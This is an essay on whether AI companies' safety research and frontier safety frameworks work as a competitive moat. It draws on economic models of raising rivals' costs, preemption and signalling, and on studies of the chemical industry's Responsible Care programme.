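# When AI Safety Research Also Works as a Competitive Moat: Evidence from Responsible Care, Forest Certification and AI Labs

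## What it means for safety work to protect a company from competitors

Companies that build advanced AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ researchers to study the dangers of their own products and publish promises about how they will handle those dangers. A full policy of this kind, called a frontier safety framework, states which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's 2026 assessment for the research organisation GovAI. The work behind these policies may lower the risk to the public. It may also give the company an edge over its competitors, and observers of the industry disagree about how large each effect is.

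The security researcher Niels Provos (2026) argues in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that safety work shuts out competitors once the law makes it a condition of releasing a model. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, evaluators and lawyers, so a rule requiring them would create a barrier for competitors that don't yet have them. Provos applies the argument to a federal framework that Anthropic has proposed, and thinks it holds whether the company acted from conviction, commercial interest or some mixture of the two.

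Anthropic (2026) says that competition over safety raises standards across the industry, which it calls a "race to the top". In its account, one company publishes a demanding policy, others feel pressure to match it, and the common practice may later become law. As evidence, Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own.

Other critics think the promises are easy to make and change very little. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that companies which write their own rules and judge their own compliance do not keep to rules that obstruct a release. Gallagher draws on records from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to these policies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety."

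Much of the disagreement is about how easily rivals can copy safety work. Provos's argument depends on the work being expensive for a challenger to reproduce, while a race to the top requires rivals to reproduce it. If Gallagher is right, any company can have a policy on paper at little cost. These claims cannot all hold for the same piece of work, but they could easily hold for different pieces, since a written pledge takes some drafting and a reliable filter against questions about weapons takes a research team.

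The record so far gives some support to each side. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that a panel of outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Companies may therefore copy each other in weakening their commitments as well as in strengthening them. On the other hand, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023 and found an average of 52% and a top score of 83%. That wide a spread is some evidence against the view that the promises are all equally empty, although the high scorers might have behaved the same way without promising anything.

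### Four terms

A moat is an advantage that lasts because competitors cannot cheaply copy it or get round it. A café has a moat if it holds the only licence that will ever be granted on its street, whereas a café with better coffee loses its advantage once the café across the road buys the same beans.

Lab safety research is an AI developer's work to make its models behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities and prevent misuse. For example, it produces the filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. This work is hard to separate from ordinary product development, because customers will pay for a model that behaves as its makers intend.

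A voluntary programme is a set of standards that firms choose to join and that goes beyond what the law requires. One example is forest certification, which puts a label on printer paper made with wood from well-managed forests. AI companies have joined shared lists of promises, such as the White House commitments. Their frontier safety frameworks fit the definition more loosely because each company writes its own, though the major American AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to keep and follow such frameworks.

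External harm falls on people other than the firm that causes it and its customers. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, gives the standard example of a factory that pollutes a river and harms the fisheries downstream, but has no financial reason to stop. Such harm is different from risk to the business, which companies must by law describe to investors. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. The filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that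 the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public.

### Five ways safety work can pay

Safety work can bring a company money in five ways:

1. It can make a better product.
2. It can earn the company a trusted name.
3. It can protect the reputation that the whole industry shares.
4. It can keep a stricter law from passing.
5. It can lead to a law that burdens rivals more than the company itself.

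Safety work can give one firm, or a few, an advantage over rivals through a better product, a trusted name or a law that burdens those rivals. It can also protect the whole industry's reputation or help prevent a stricter law. Every firm in the industry shares those benefits, so they cannot protect one firm from another, though they may explain why firms spend money on safety.

Mortgage lending shows how safety research can improve a product. The law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they cannot legally use a model whose workings nobody can explain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay about research into what happens inside AI models. He announced that Anthropic would try to turn such research into a "unique advantage", and told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more in it themselves.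 Whether the advantage lasts depends a good deal on how much of the method Anthropic publishes. The company's motives are a poor guide to whether it will last, because research begun out of conviction can still become a selling point. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei offered Anthropic's early interpretability work as a sign of its commitment, saying it had little or no commercial value.

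A trusted name makes a firm money only if outsiders can tell careful firms from careless ones. Lenox argues that careful firms can charge more when buyers can tell the difference, but he thinks they usually can't, because the public rarely sees how a factory operates. Campaigners then pick their targets by size and visibility. Outsiders have begun to grade AI companies, but only roughly. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic came first with a C+, just ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. Mistral, a European company that releases open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), received a failing grade and complained to Axios that the method penalises its way of working.

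A reputation for safety can also lose a company business. Anthropic's filing warned investors that its stance might bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company had already faced some in February 2026, when President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to permit uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute and the lawsuits that followed.

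The chemical industry learned that its firms share a reputation when an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Union Carbide suffered financially, and investors also marked down the shares of other chemical companies. Lenox compares an industry's reputation to a common fishery, because every firm draws on it, including those that do nothing to maintain it. A firm can therefore benefit from the reputation while its rivals pay to maintain it, which economists call free riding. American chemical makers started Responsible Care, a joint programme of safety and environmental standards, in 1989, largely to repair the industry's public reputation.

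The chemical makers also hoped to hold off regulation. Economists call it preemption when firms act voluntarily to keep legislators from passing a stricter law, and the chemical makers' trade association argued openly that industry could cut pollution at lower cost than government could. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, saw something similar in AI companies' promises to the White House, telling Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Every firm gains when a strict law fails to pass, but the firms that draft the substitute can fit it to what they already do.

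A company may instead want a law that costs it less than it costs competitors, because it can then come out ahead even if its own costs rise. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. In an extreme example of law as a barrier, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US federal airline regulator, approved no new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, blames regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, has similarly warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*.

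### Two questions for every case

Each programme raises two questions, whether it reduced the risk to outsiders and whether it put rivals at a disadvantage. Both require a comparison with what would have happened without the programme, since pollution may already have been falling across the industry and a rival may have been losing ground for other reasons. Knowing which firms joined is not enough to answer either question. Lenox classifies firms by whether they join a programme and whether they actually restrain themselves, which allows for firms that join and change nothing and firms that improve without joining.

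Either answer to the first question can go with either answer to the second, as four invented cases show.

| | Rivals at a disadvantage | Rivals at no disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk fell** | A compulsory test catches dangerous models, and only companies with large testing teams can afford it. | A company publishes a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and its competitors install it. |
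| **Risk did not fall** | A licence demands years of paperwork that detects nothing, and a cheaper competitor stays out of the market. | Every company signs the same promise and carries on as before. |

Anthropic's race to the top would lower risk without putting rivals at a disadvantage. A useful but expensive test would protect the public and also hold competitors back, while in Gallagher's account the promises do neither. Provos mostly expects a release rule to disadvantage rivals and add little safety, because he thinks it would bind law-abiding American companies while the same abilities remained available in open-weight models.

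The remaining combination, in which a rule reduces risk and also hurts rivals, gets less attention in the dispute and arguably deserves more. Proving that such a rule creates a moat doesn't show that it fails to protect the public. Somebody still has to judge whether the added safety justifies the lost competition. Provos is closer to this position than his title suggests. He accepts the precautionary case for guarding against AI-assisted biological attacks, but objects that the enforceable part of Anthropic's proposal applies to releasing models rather than to the later physical steps, such as synthesizing a pathogen.

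### Why older industries serve as evidence

AI companies' safety policies are recent and unstable. Anthropic's went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 by July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the company dropped its pledge to pause along the way. Responsible Care and forest certification have run for decades, so researchers have had time to count factories' toxic emissions, study forests in satellite images and compare members with firms that stayed out. The incentives in these industries also look similar to those in AI. Outsiders bear much of the harm and have trouble seeing which firms are careful, and the firms know that a government may step in.

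One important difference, however, is that there are few AI companies. A dozen firms with safety frameworks are too few for the statistical comparisons that researchers can make among chemical plants. A single firm's absence may also matter more in AI. The firms that stayed out of Responsible Care tended to be small or to produce few chemicals, and Lenox supposes that people outside the industry did not much mind their absence. Anthropic argues that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slowed down alone might only let a less careful one take the lead. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real, but add that the same reasoning implies Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

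AI also changes faster than the institutions and research that might check it. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the technology can go from an amusing toy to something with the abilities of a country of geniuses in the years Congress may take to act. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models posed a biological risk, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

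The hardest difference to deal with is that catastrophic harm from AI is more difficult to measure than pollution. An inspector can sample a river every week, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never, so a year without one is little evidence of whether the risk rose or fell. The harm could also be too large for the usual ways of pricing danger. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover such an event. Tests of the models do not settle the question either. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it does not consider those results strong evidence that the risk is high. Any judgement about whether AI safety work has reduced catastrophic risk must therefore rest on indirect signs, such as whether a filter withstands attack.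 The effect on rivals should be easier to measure, because compliance costs, prices and the arrival of new competitors leave records in AI much as they do in chemicals or timber.

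## Economic models of when a firm profits from safety

Whether a safety rule holds a rival back depends on how much the rule costs each firm and how the firms respond. Economists study this with simple models, and most of those below involve only two firms and some school algebra. The models leave out a great deal, but they show which facts about a firm would matter.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways a firm can harm a competitor. A large firm can sell below cost until a smaller one leaves the market, but it loses money faster than the smaller firm and may not recover it later. Raising the competitor's costs is profitable sooner, because the competitor cuts its output and the market price rises. The large firm then profits even if the competitor stays in the market. One example is a compulsory product standard, which may shut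 rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

Suppose an established firm (the incumbent) and a rival sell the same product, and each decides how much to make, taking the other's output as given. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 20 to make. The market settles where neither firm could earn more by changing its output alone. A safety rule then raises both firms' unit costs.

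| | No rule | Rule adds 2 to the incumbent's cost and 10 to the rival's | Rule adds 5 to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 46.7 | 50.7 | 50 |
| Incumbent's output | 26.7 | 28.7 | 25 |
| Rival's output | 26.7 | 20.7 | 25 |
| Incumbent's profit | 711 | 822 | 625 |
| Rival's profit | 711 | 427 | 625 |

The uneven rule makes the incumbent richer although its own costs have gone up. The even rule hurts both firms.

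Suppose the rule adds *a* to the incumbent's unit cost and *b* to the rival's. Each firm maximizes its profit by subtracting its own unit cost and the other firm's output from 100 and producing half of what remains. Solving the two equations gives the incumbent an output of (80 − 2*a* + *b*)/3. Its profit is the square of its output, because its margin on each unit equals the number of units it sells. Its output without the rule is 80/3, so it gains from the rule only when *b* is greater than 2*a*, meaning that the rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as the incumbent's.

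The factor of two is specific to this example. In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1986) gave a more general condition for a large firm facing many small competitors. The strategy is profitable if, with the large firm's output unchanged, the price would rise by more than its average cost does. They found this more likely when neither customers' purchases nor the small firms' output responds much to price. For the two firms above, the price would rise by half of *b*, which must exceed *a*, so the two conditions agree.

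Whether the rule is a good one depends on how much external harm it prevents. In the example, it lowers the firms' combined profit by 173 and costs customers about 205, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up, so it is worth having if it prevents external harm worth more than about 379. Salop and Scheffman also found cases in which the small firms' profits rise along with the large firm's, so a firm that supports an expensive rule isn't necessarily hurting its competitors.

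A firm may be able to raise its rivals' costs without a law. Salop and Scheffman include advertising and research races among the ways to do this, since a firm that spends efficiently can force less efficient ones to match it. Anthropic's "race to the top" could work this way if competitors felt obliged to match its safety policies and if matching them cost competitors much more than it cost Anthropic.

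### When compliance costs the same at any size

A testing team or a legal department is a fixed cost, meaning it costs roughly the same however much the company sells. The twofold condition does not apply to fixed costs. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a rule that costs it at least as much as it costs its rival, if the rule drives the rival out. They add that the costs of complying with regulation are typically fixed.

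In the market above, a single firm would make 40 units, charge 60 and earn 1,600. Two firms would earn 711 each. Suppose a rule costs each firm 720 regardless of output, so that both would lose money if they stayed. If the rival leaves, the incumbent keeps 880, which is more than the 711 it earned before the rule. It would still gain if its own cost were 850, and would be worse off only if that cost exceeded about 889.

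A smaller fixed cost might be enough to keep the rival out. If the rival expects the incumbent to make the full 40 units, it can earn at most 400, so any fixed cost above that deters it. Hviid and Olczak argue that the rival should expect the incumbent to produce that much, because a firm that raises everyone's costs and then leaves the market would have done better by doing nothing.

Much depends on the assumption that the incumbent is the firm that stays in the market. Two identical firms facing the same cost have equal reason to leave, so the incumbent needs some other advantage, such as having committed to its output first. With that advantage, the incumbent may stay even if it is the less efficient firm. Hviid and Olczak suggest that higher fixed costs may also have more durable effects than higher unit costs, because they are more likely to make a rival leave and to change the terms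 of entry permanently. That makes higher fixed costs closer to a competitive moat. For an AI safety rule, the relevant comparison is between the fixed cost and what a smaller developer could hope to earn.

### Exceeding the rules to invite a stricter one

A law has to pass before it can burden anyone, and a government that wants to do right by the public may doubt that the industry can afford it. In Denicolò's *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008), a firm removes that doubt by meeting the stricter standard before it has to. The model has two firms and two technologies. The clean one costs more than the dirty one, and one firm always has the cheaper way of using it, perhaps because it owns the know-how. The firms know how expensive the clean technology is, while the government does not. Events then run as follows:

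1. The firms learn whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive.
2. No rule is in force, and the low-cost firm decides whether to adopt the clean technology anyway. Its competitor stays with the dirty one.
3. The government sees this choice, revises its estimate of the cost and decides whether to make the clean technology compulsory.
4. The firms compete again, under the rule if there is one.

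In a version of the earlier market, the clean technology adds 2 to the low-cost firm's unit cost and 10 to its competitor's if it is cheap, and 6 and 14 if it is expensive. A compulsory rule would raise the low-cost firm's profit from 711 to 822 in the cheap case and to 747 in the expensive one. The firm wants the rule in both cases, so the government learns nothing if the firm merely announces that the technology is cheap.

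Adopting the technology alone is more persuasive. While its competitor stays dirty, the low-cost firm loses 69 in profit if the technology is cheap and 197 if it is expensive. The rule that follows is worth 111 to the firm in the cheap case and 36 in the expensive one. If the two periods count equally, going first would gain the firm 41 if the technology is cheap and lose it 161 if it is expensive. The firm therefore goes first only when the technology is cheap, so the government can infer from the adoption that it is cheap.

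The result also depends on the government's incentives. Suppose the rule would prevent external harm worth 500 and cost firms and customers 379 in the cheap case and 635 in the expensive one. A government that knew which case it faced would want the rule only in the cheap case. If it initially believes the cheap case has a one-in-three chance, it leaves the industry alone until the firm acts.

If the firm values later profits at less than about 0.63 times present profits, it never goes first, and the public may miss a rule worth having. If it values them at more than about 5.5 times present profits, perhaps because the rule will last for many years, going first can be profitable even when the technology is expensive. Denicolò finds two possible outcomes in this case. In the one he considers more reasonable, the firm bluffs about 45% of the time with these numbers, and the government sometimes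 passes a rule that costs more than it is worth. He calls this "over-overcompliance".

In Denicolò's model, when firms compete on output, the low-cost firm gains only if its cost advantage exceeds its own added cost, *a*. This is the twofold condition again, since the competitor's cost must then rise by more than 2*a*. Another version requires no cost advantage. The competitor has yet to enter the market and must pay a fixed cost to do so, and the rule makes entry unprofitable.

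Denicolò regards his conditions as restrictive, though he thinks they may fit the oil company ARCO and the chemical maker DuPont. The model is still useful because, in its low-cost case, the same voluntary act benefits the public and puts the competitor at a disadvantage. The firm acts because it wants to burden its competitor.

### Restraint that keeps a law from passing

Firms may also improve their conduct to prevent any law from being passed. Denicolò (2000) observed in an earlier draft, *A Signalling Model of Environmental Overcompliance*, that such models assume tighter regulation lowers every firm's profit, which is generally true when firms are alike.

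Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built such a model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Firms first choose how much to regulate themselves. Citizens then decide whether to pay the cost of organising for a law, and if they do, both groups spend money to influence what it requires.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens, who would have to spend 4 organising for it. The law would cost firms 12, plus another 3 spent fighting it. If the firms do nothing, citizens organise and gain a net 6, while the firms lose 15. If the firms instead cut their pollution by an amount worth 6 to citizens, at a cost of perhaps 7, a campaign would bring citizens only 4 more. That is just what it would cost them, so they have no reason to start one. Compared with the law passing, the firms save 8 and citizens are no worse off. If the firms cut pollution slightly more, both sides gain.

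Pollution falls in this example, but by less than it would have under the law. The difference depends on how hard it is for citizens to organise. If a campaign cost them 9, restraint worth only 1 to them would be enough to prevent it.

The model therefore predicts that firms will restrain themselves more when the threat of a law is greater. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this with American data on toxic chemical releases, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat. They found that larger membership went with larger reductions in releases. The result supports the link between political pressure and restraint, but membership is an imperfect measure. Group members might also boycott polluters or press officials to enforce existing laws, and either could reduce releases even if no firm was trying to prevent a new law.

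They also worked out when self-regulation leaves everybody at least as well off, after counting the costs of lobbying and campaigning. Firms restrain themselves only if doing so costs less than facing the campaign and the law, and citizens refrain from organising only if they do at least as well as they would by organising. For both to hold, the threat of a law must be real and citizens must be able to judge what the firms have done. The restraint must also last, because firms that abandon it after the campaigners disband still benefit from having avoided the law. People whom no campaign represents may still lose. Denicolò notes that Lyon and Maxwell found, in a later preemption model, that voluntary action isn't always good for society.

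Since a firm that did nothing escapes the law as well, each firm is tempted to let the others do the restraining.

### When a promise is informative

Outsiders who cannot inspect a firm may still judge it by what it is willing to pay for. Spence (1973) developed this reasoning for education in *Job Market Signaling*. In the standard version of the model, which Kurlat and Scheuer describe in *Signaling to Experts*, schooling does not raise a worker's output but is more burdensome for less productive workers. Employers can therefore treat it as evidence of ability.

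By the same logic, a safety promise is informative if being believed is worth more than the promise costs a careful firm but less than it costs a careless one. An action that meets this condition is a costly signal.

Suppose that half the firms in an industry are careful and that any firm gains $10 million if customers believe it is careful. A promise to test every product before release costs a careful firm $4 million, because it already does most of the testing. The same promise costs a careless firm $15 million in new staff and delays. A careful firm therefore gains $6 million by promising, while a careless firm would lose $5 million. Only careful firms make the promise, so customers can correctly infer that a firm that makes it is careful.

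If the promise is instead a general statement of principles that costs a careful firm $1 million and a careless one $2 million, it is cheap enough that both kinds of firm make it. Half of the firms that promise are careful, as before, so the customer learns nothing. A firm that refused to sign might still look bad, which could keep an empty promise in use long after people have stopped believing it. A promise that cost careful firms $12 million would also be uninformative, because no firm would make it.

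The relevant cost to a careless firm is that of its cheapest option, which may be to make a promise and then break it. Suppose a firm that breaks the testing promise has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost it $30 million. The promise now costs the careless firm $3 million on average instead of $15 million, so it promises too. If outside inspectors raised the chance of exposure to 50%, the expected cost would return to $15 million and the promise would be informative again. The promise's wording is the same in both cases, so its strictness alone is a poor guide to whether to believe it.

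If trust came to be worth $20 million, even the careless firm would pay the full $15 million to look careful. It might then do the testing, which would be good for the public, but the promise would no longer distinguish the two firms. A signal can also identify the careful firm without making anyone safer, just as schooling in Spence's model identifies more productive workers without making them more productive. An informative promise doesn't protect one careful firm from another, since both can afford to make it.

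### Why copying removes the advantage

In the two-firm market, suppose that research costing 150 would cut the incumbent's unit cost by 6, perhaps because its product fails less often and it pays fewer refunds. If the rival cannot copy the method, the incumbent's profit before research costs rises from 711 to 940, a gain of 229 that more than covers the research. If the rival copies it at no cost, both firms earn 822 before research costs. The incumbent then gains only 111, less than it spent, and has no advantage over its rival.

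A firm that expects to be copied will therefore not pay for this research, even though the two firms together would have gained 221 from it and their customers another 221. The total of 442 is about three times the cost. Economists use the term "spillovers" for benefits that others receive without paying, and spillovers are a standard argument for public research grants. A firm can limit them through secrecy or patents, but this also slows the spread of whatever makes the product safer.

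Copying also weakens the strategy of raising rivals' costs. In Denicolò's model, the low-cost firm gains from a rule because its competitor cannot use the clean technology as cheaply. If the firm published its method and the competitor could use it equally well, a rule that raised both firms' unit costs by the same amount would lower both firms' profits.

AI safety research seems likely to spill over to competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic analysis of insurance for AI developers, gives two reasons: research produces ideas, which spread more easily than machines, and much of its cost comes at the start. It also notes that California, where many AI researchers work, does not enforce noncompete agreements, so researchers can take what they know to a competitor. A few months' lead may still be valuable in a fast-moving industry, but a firm has to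 keep renewing it.

### Why firms underfund work that benefits others

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition should produce plenty of safety work that customers notice, since a developer whose chatbot stopped inventing facts would win business from its competitors. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable advantage, because the company has to spend money now on an event that may never happen, and a young company worries more about falling behind this year. The paper cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. The survey suggests underfunding but cannot measure it, since people in most fields might say the same of work they value.

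Even ordinary product safety can fall short when one company supplies many others. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a developer that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of these mistakes, and the developer gains from preventing them only through the fees it can charge. Because it bargains with each agency separately, it collects only part of the value of its safety work and may do too little, even though the agencies would be willing to pay for more if they acted together.

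Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect. Tsoy found that they generally spend more on their own safety training than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each hopes to gain an advantage over the others. The model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophic risks. It therefore explains why a developer might underfund safety even where its customers want it, which is a milder problem than harm to people who are not its customers.

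Companies have even less reason to invest in safety when it benefits outsiders who don't pay them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists harm to third parties among the reasons companies may invest too little in reducing risk. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to emergency preparation, which benefits society broadly while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps capacity in reserve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the same problem for tests of AI models. Once a test is public, regulators and customers can rely on its results without paying for it, and harder tests are needed as models improve.

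However, a catastrophe could also destroy the company that caused it, which gives even a selfish firm some reason to take care. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once their technology gets ahead of that knowledge, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the companies are level with each other, both pause if they are only slightly ahead of safety knowledge and race if they are far ahead. They are more likely to pause when safety knowledge advances faster, the danger of disaster is greater, or they care more about future profits. The firms in this model count only their own losses, so they would still take less care than the public would want. They also don't pay for the safety research, and the model doesn't explain who would.

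### What each model predicts

The models' predictions overlap, so a single observation seldom shows which one applies. A stricter law that follows voluntary improvements fits Denicolò's account, but the firm may instead have tried to preempt the law and failed, or succeeded only in making it less strict. The firm's lobbying position before the law passed is a better clue. A firm attempting preemption would prefer no new law, while one that expects the law to burden its rivals may lobby for it.

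| Model | What the firm does | What happens to rivals | What happens to external harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' unit costs | Supports a rule that is cheaper for it than for others | They usually sell less, and the price usually rises | May fall or stay the same, depending on the rule |
| Raising fixed costs | Supports a rule even if it pays as much as its rivals | Some leave or never enter | May fall or stay the same, depending on the rule |
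| Exceeding the rules to invite a law | Improves first, then welcomes a compulsory standard | Those with higher compliance costs lose once the law passes | Falls, though sometimes at too high a cost |
| Preemption | Improves when a law threatens, and opposes the law | No disadvantage, even for firms that did nothing | Falls, but probably by less than under the law |
| Informative promise | Promises only if it is careful | Careless firms stay silent and lose trust | May not change, since careful firms were already careful |
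| Uninformative promise | Promises whether or not it is careful | No disadvantage | Does not change |
| Research that rivals can copy | Spends little, or keeps its methods secret | They catch up at low cost | Falls across the industry if somebody pays for the research |

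## Factory records: whether Responsible Care and similar programmes reduced harm

In the models, voluntary programmes can reduce harm a good deal or not at all, so only records can show what a given programme did. Few industries keep good records, but American chemical makers do, because their plants have had to report releases of toxic chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. Employers must also report deaths and other serious accidents to the federal workplace-safety agency. Economists have used both sets of records to test Responsible Care.

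### What Responsible Care required

The chemical industry's reputation declined throughout the 1980s, and Bhopal was the most prominent of several events that damaged it. By 1990 only 14% of the public thought well of the industry, down from 30% in 1980, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Polls suggested that only people living within a few miles of a plant could tell one chemical company from another. The large companies concluded that each could do little about public fears alone.

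American chemical producers adopted Responsible Care from Canada. According to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada, Canadian producers presented their programme to the American trade association in 1988. That association, now called the American Chemistry Council, dates its own programme to the same year, although its members did not ratify it until October 1989.

The association made participation a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 member companies, which produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, the safe use of products and emergency planning with local communities. None set a level of emissions. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and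 Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it expelled nobody in the first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

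Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. In 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required members to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, just a quarter of the plants were willing and able to supply the information.

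A careless firm could easily make this promise, so the signalling model predicts that careless firms would make it. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have worked anyway, because executives could embarrass a laggard at the association's meetings and engineers could share methods that saved money and reduced pollution. But a firm could also use its membership as a "smoke screen", citing it after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

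### Why members are hard to compare with other firms

The American Chemistry Council says that Responsible Care companies have a worker safety record nearly five times better than American manufacturing as a whole and almost three times better than the chemical industry overall. Even if both figures are right, they don't show that the programme made anyone safer, because the firms that joined may already have been safer (self-selection). Members tend to be large companies, which may have employed more safety engineers before they joined.

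Self-selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. If the firms with the dirtiest plants join because they need help or protection from scrutiny, members will pollute more than non-members even if the programme reduces their pollution somewhat. Researchers have three main ways of correcting for self-selection.

Matching pairs each member plant with a non-member plant that had a similar chance of belonging to the programme, judging by size, location and other recorded characteristics. Its weakness is that the records may omit something important, such as how much a plant's manager cares about safety.

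An instrumental variable is a factor that affects whether a firm joins a programme but has no other effect on the harm being measured. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company to join, and Dow's plant in Louisiana may then enter the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with others whose owners felt no similar pressure can isolate the effect of membership. The reasoning fails if the New Jersey plant develops a cleaner process that Dow then installs in Louisiana, because the comparison would wrongly attribute the improvement to the programme.

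A before-and-after comparison needs a change in the programme's rules. Researchers measure how much members changed after a new rule took effect and subtract the change among non-members over the same years. This removes any constant difference between the groups and any shared trend, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

### Pollution did not fall faster among members

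King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each release by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were dirtier than expected, operated in a dirtier part of the industry, or were better known. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised.

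Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also used a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with its own record to remove permanent differences between firms. In that model, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. However, the estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and most members had belonged from the start. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about saying that the programme slowed improvement, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

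Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought even this was hard to conclude from so few changes in membership. They also distrusted plants' own figures for changes in output, which King and Lenox used to estimate plant size. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) used instrumental variables to study 3,278 plants. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members' pollution may still have fallen over time. The estimated increase would offset nearly four years of that average decline.

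The size of this effect is less certain than the lack of any benefit. The earlier draft covered 2,735 plants and found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and several versions of the analysis showed a rise of 7–9%. The draft also suggested that the firms that joined were mainly those that found it harder to cut pollution, so a simple comparison would be unfair to the programme. Even after correcting for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction. The Dow problem does not obviously explain this result either, because cleaner processes spreading between plants would probably make the programme look better than it was.

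It is less clear why membership would increase pollution. King and Lenox had predicted that firms might relax once membership shielded them from outside pressure. The result fits that prediction, but a difference in emissions does not show what managers were thinking.

All these comparisons could miss reductions in pollution that the programme caused among non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years that King and Lenox studied. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the firms that stayed out. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution mostly among firms that never joined it, and their improvement would make the programme look worse when members are compared with them. But the EPA was also preparing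 stricter rules on toxic air pollution around that time, which could have had the same effect.

### Accidents probably did fall, at least for a while

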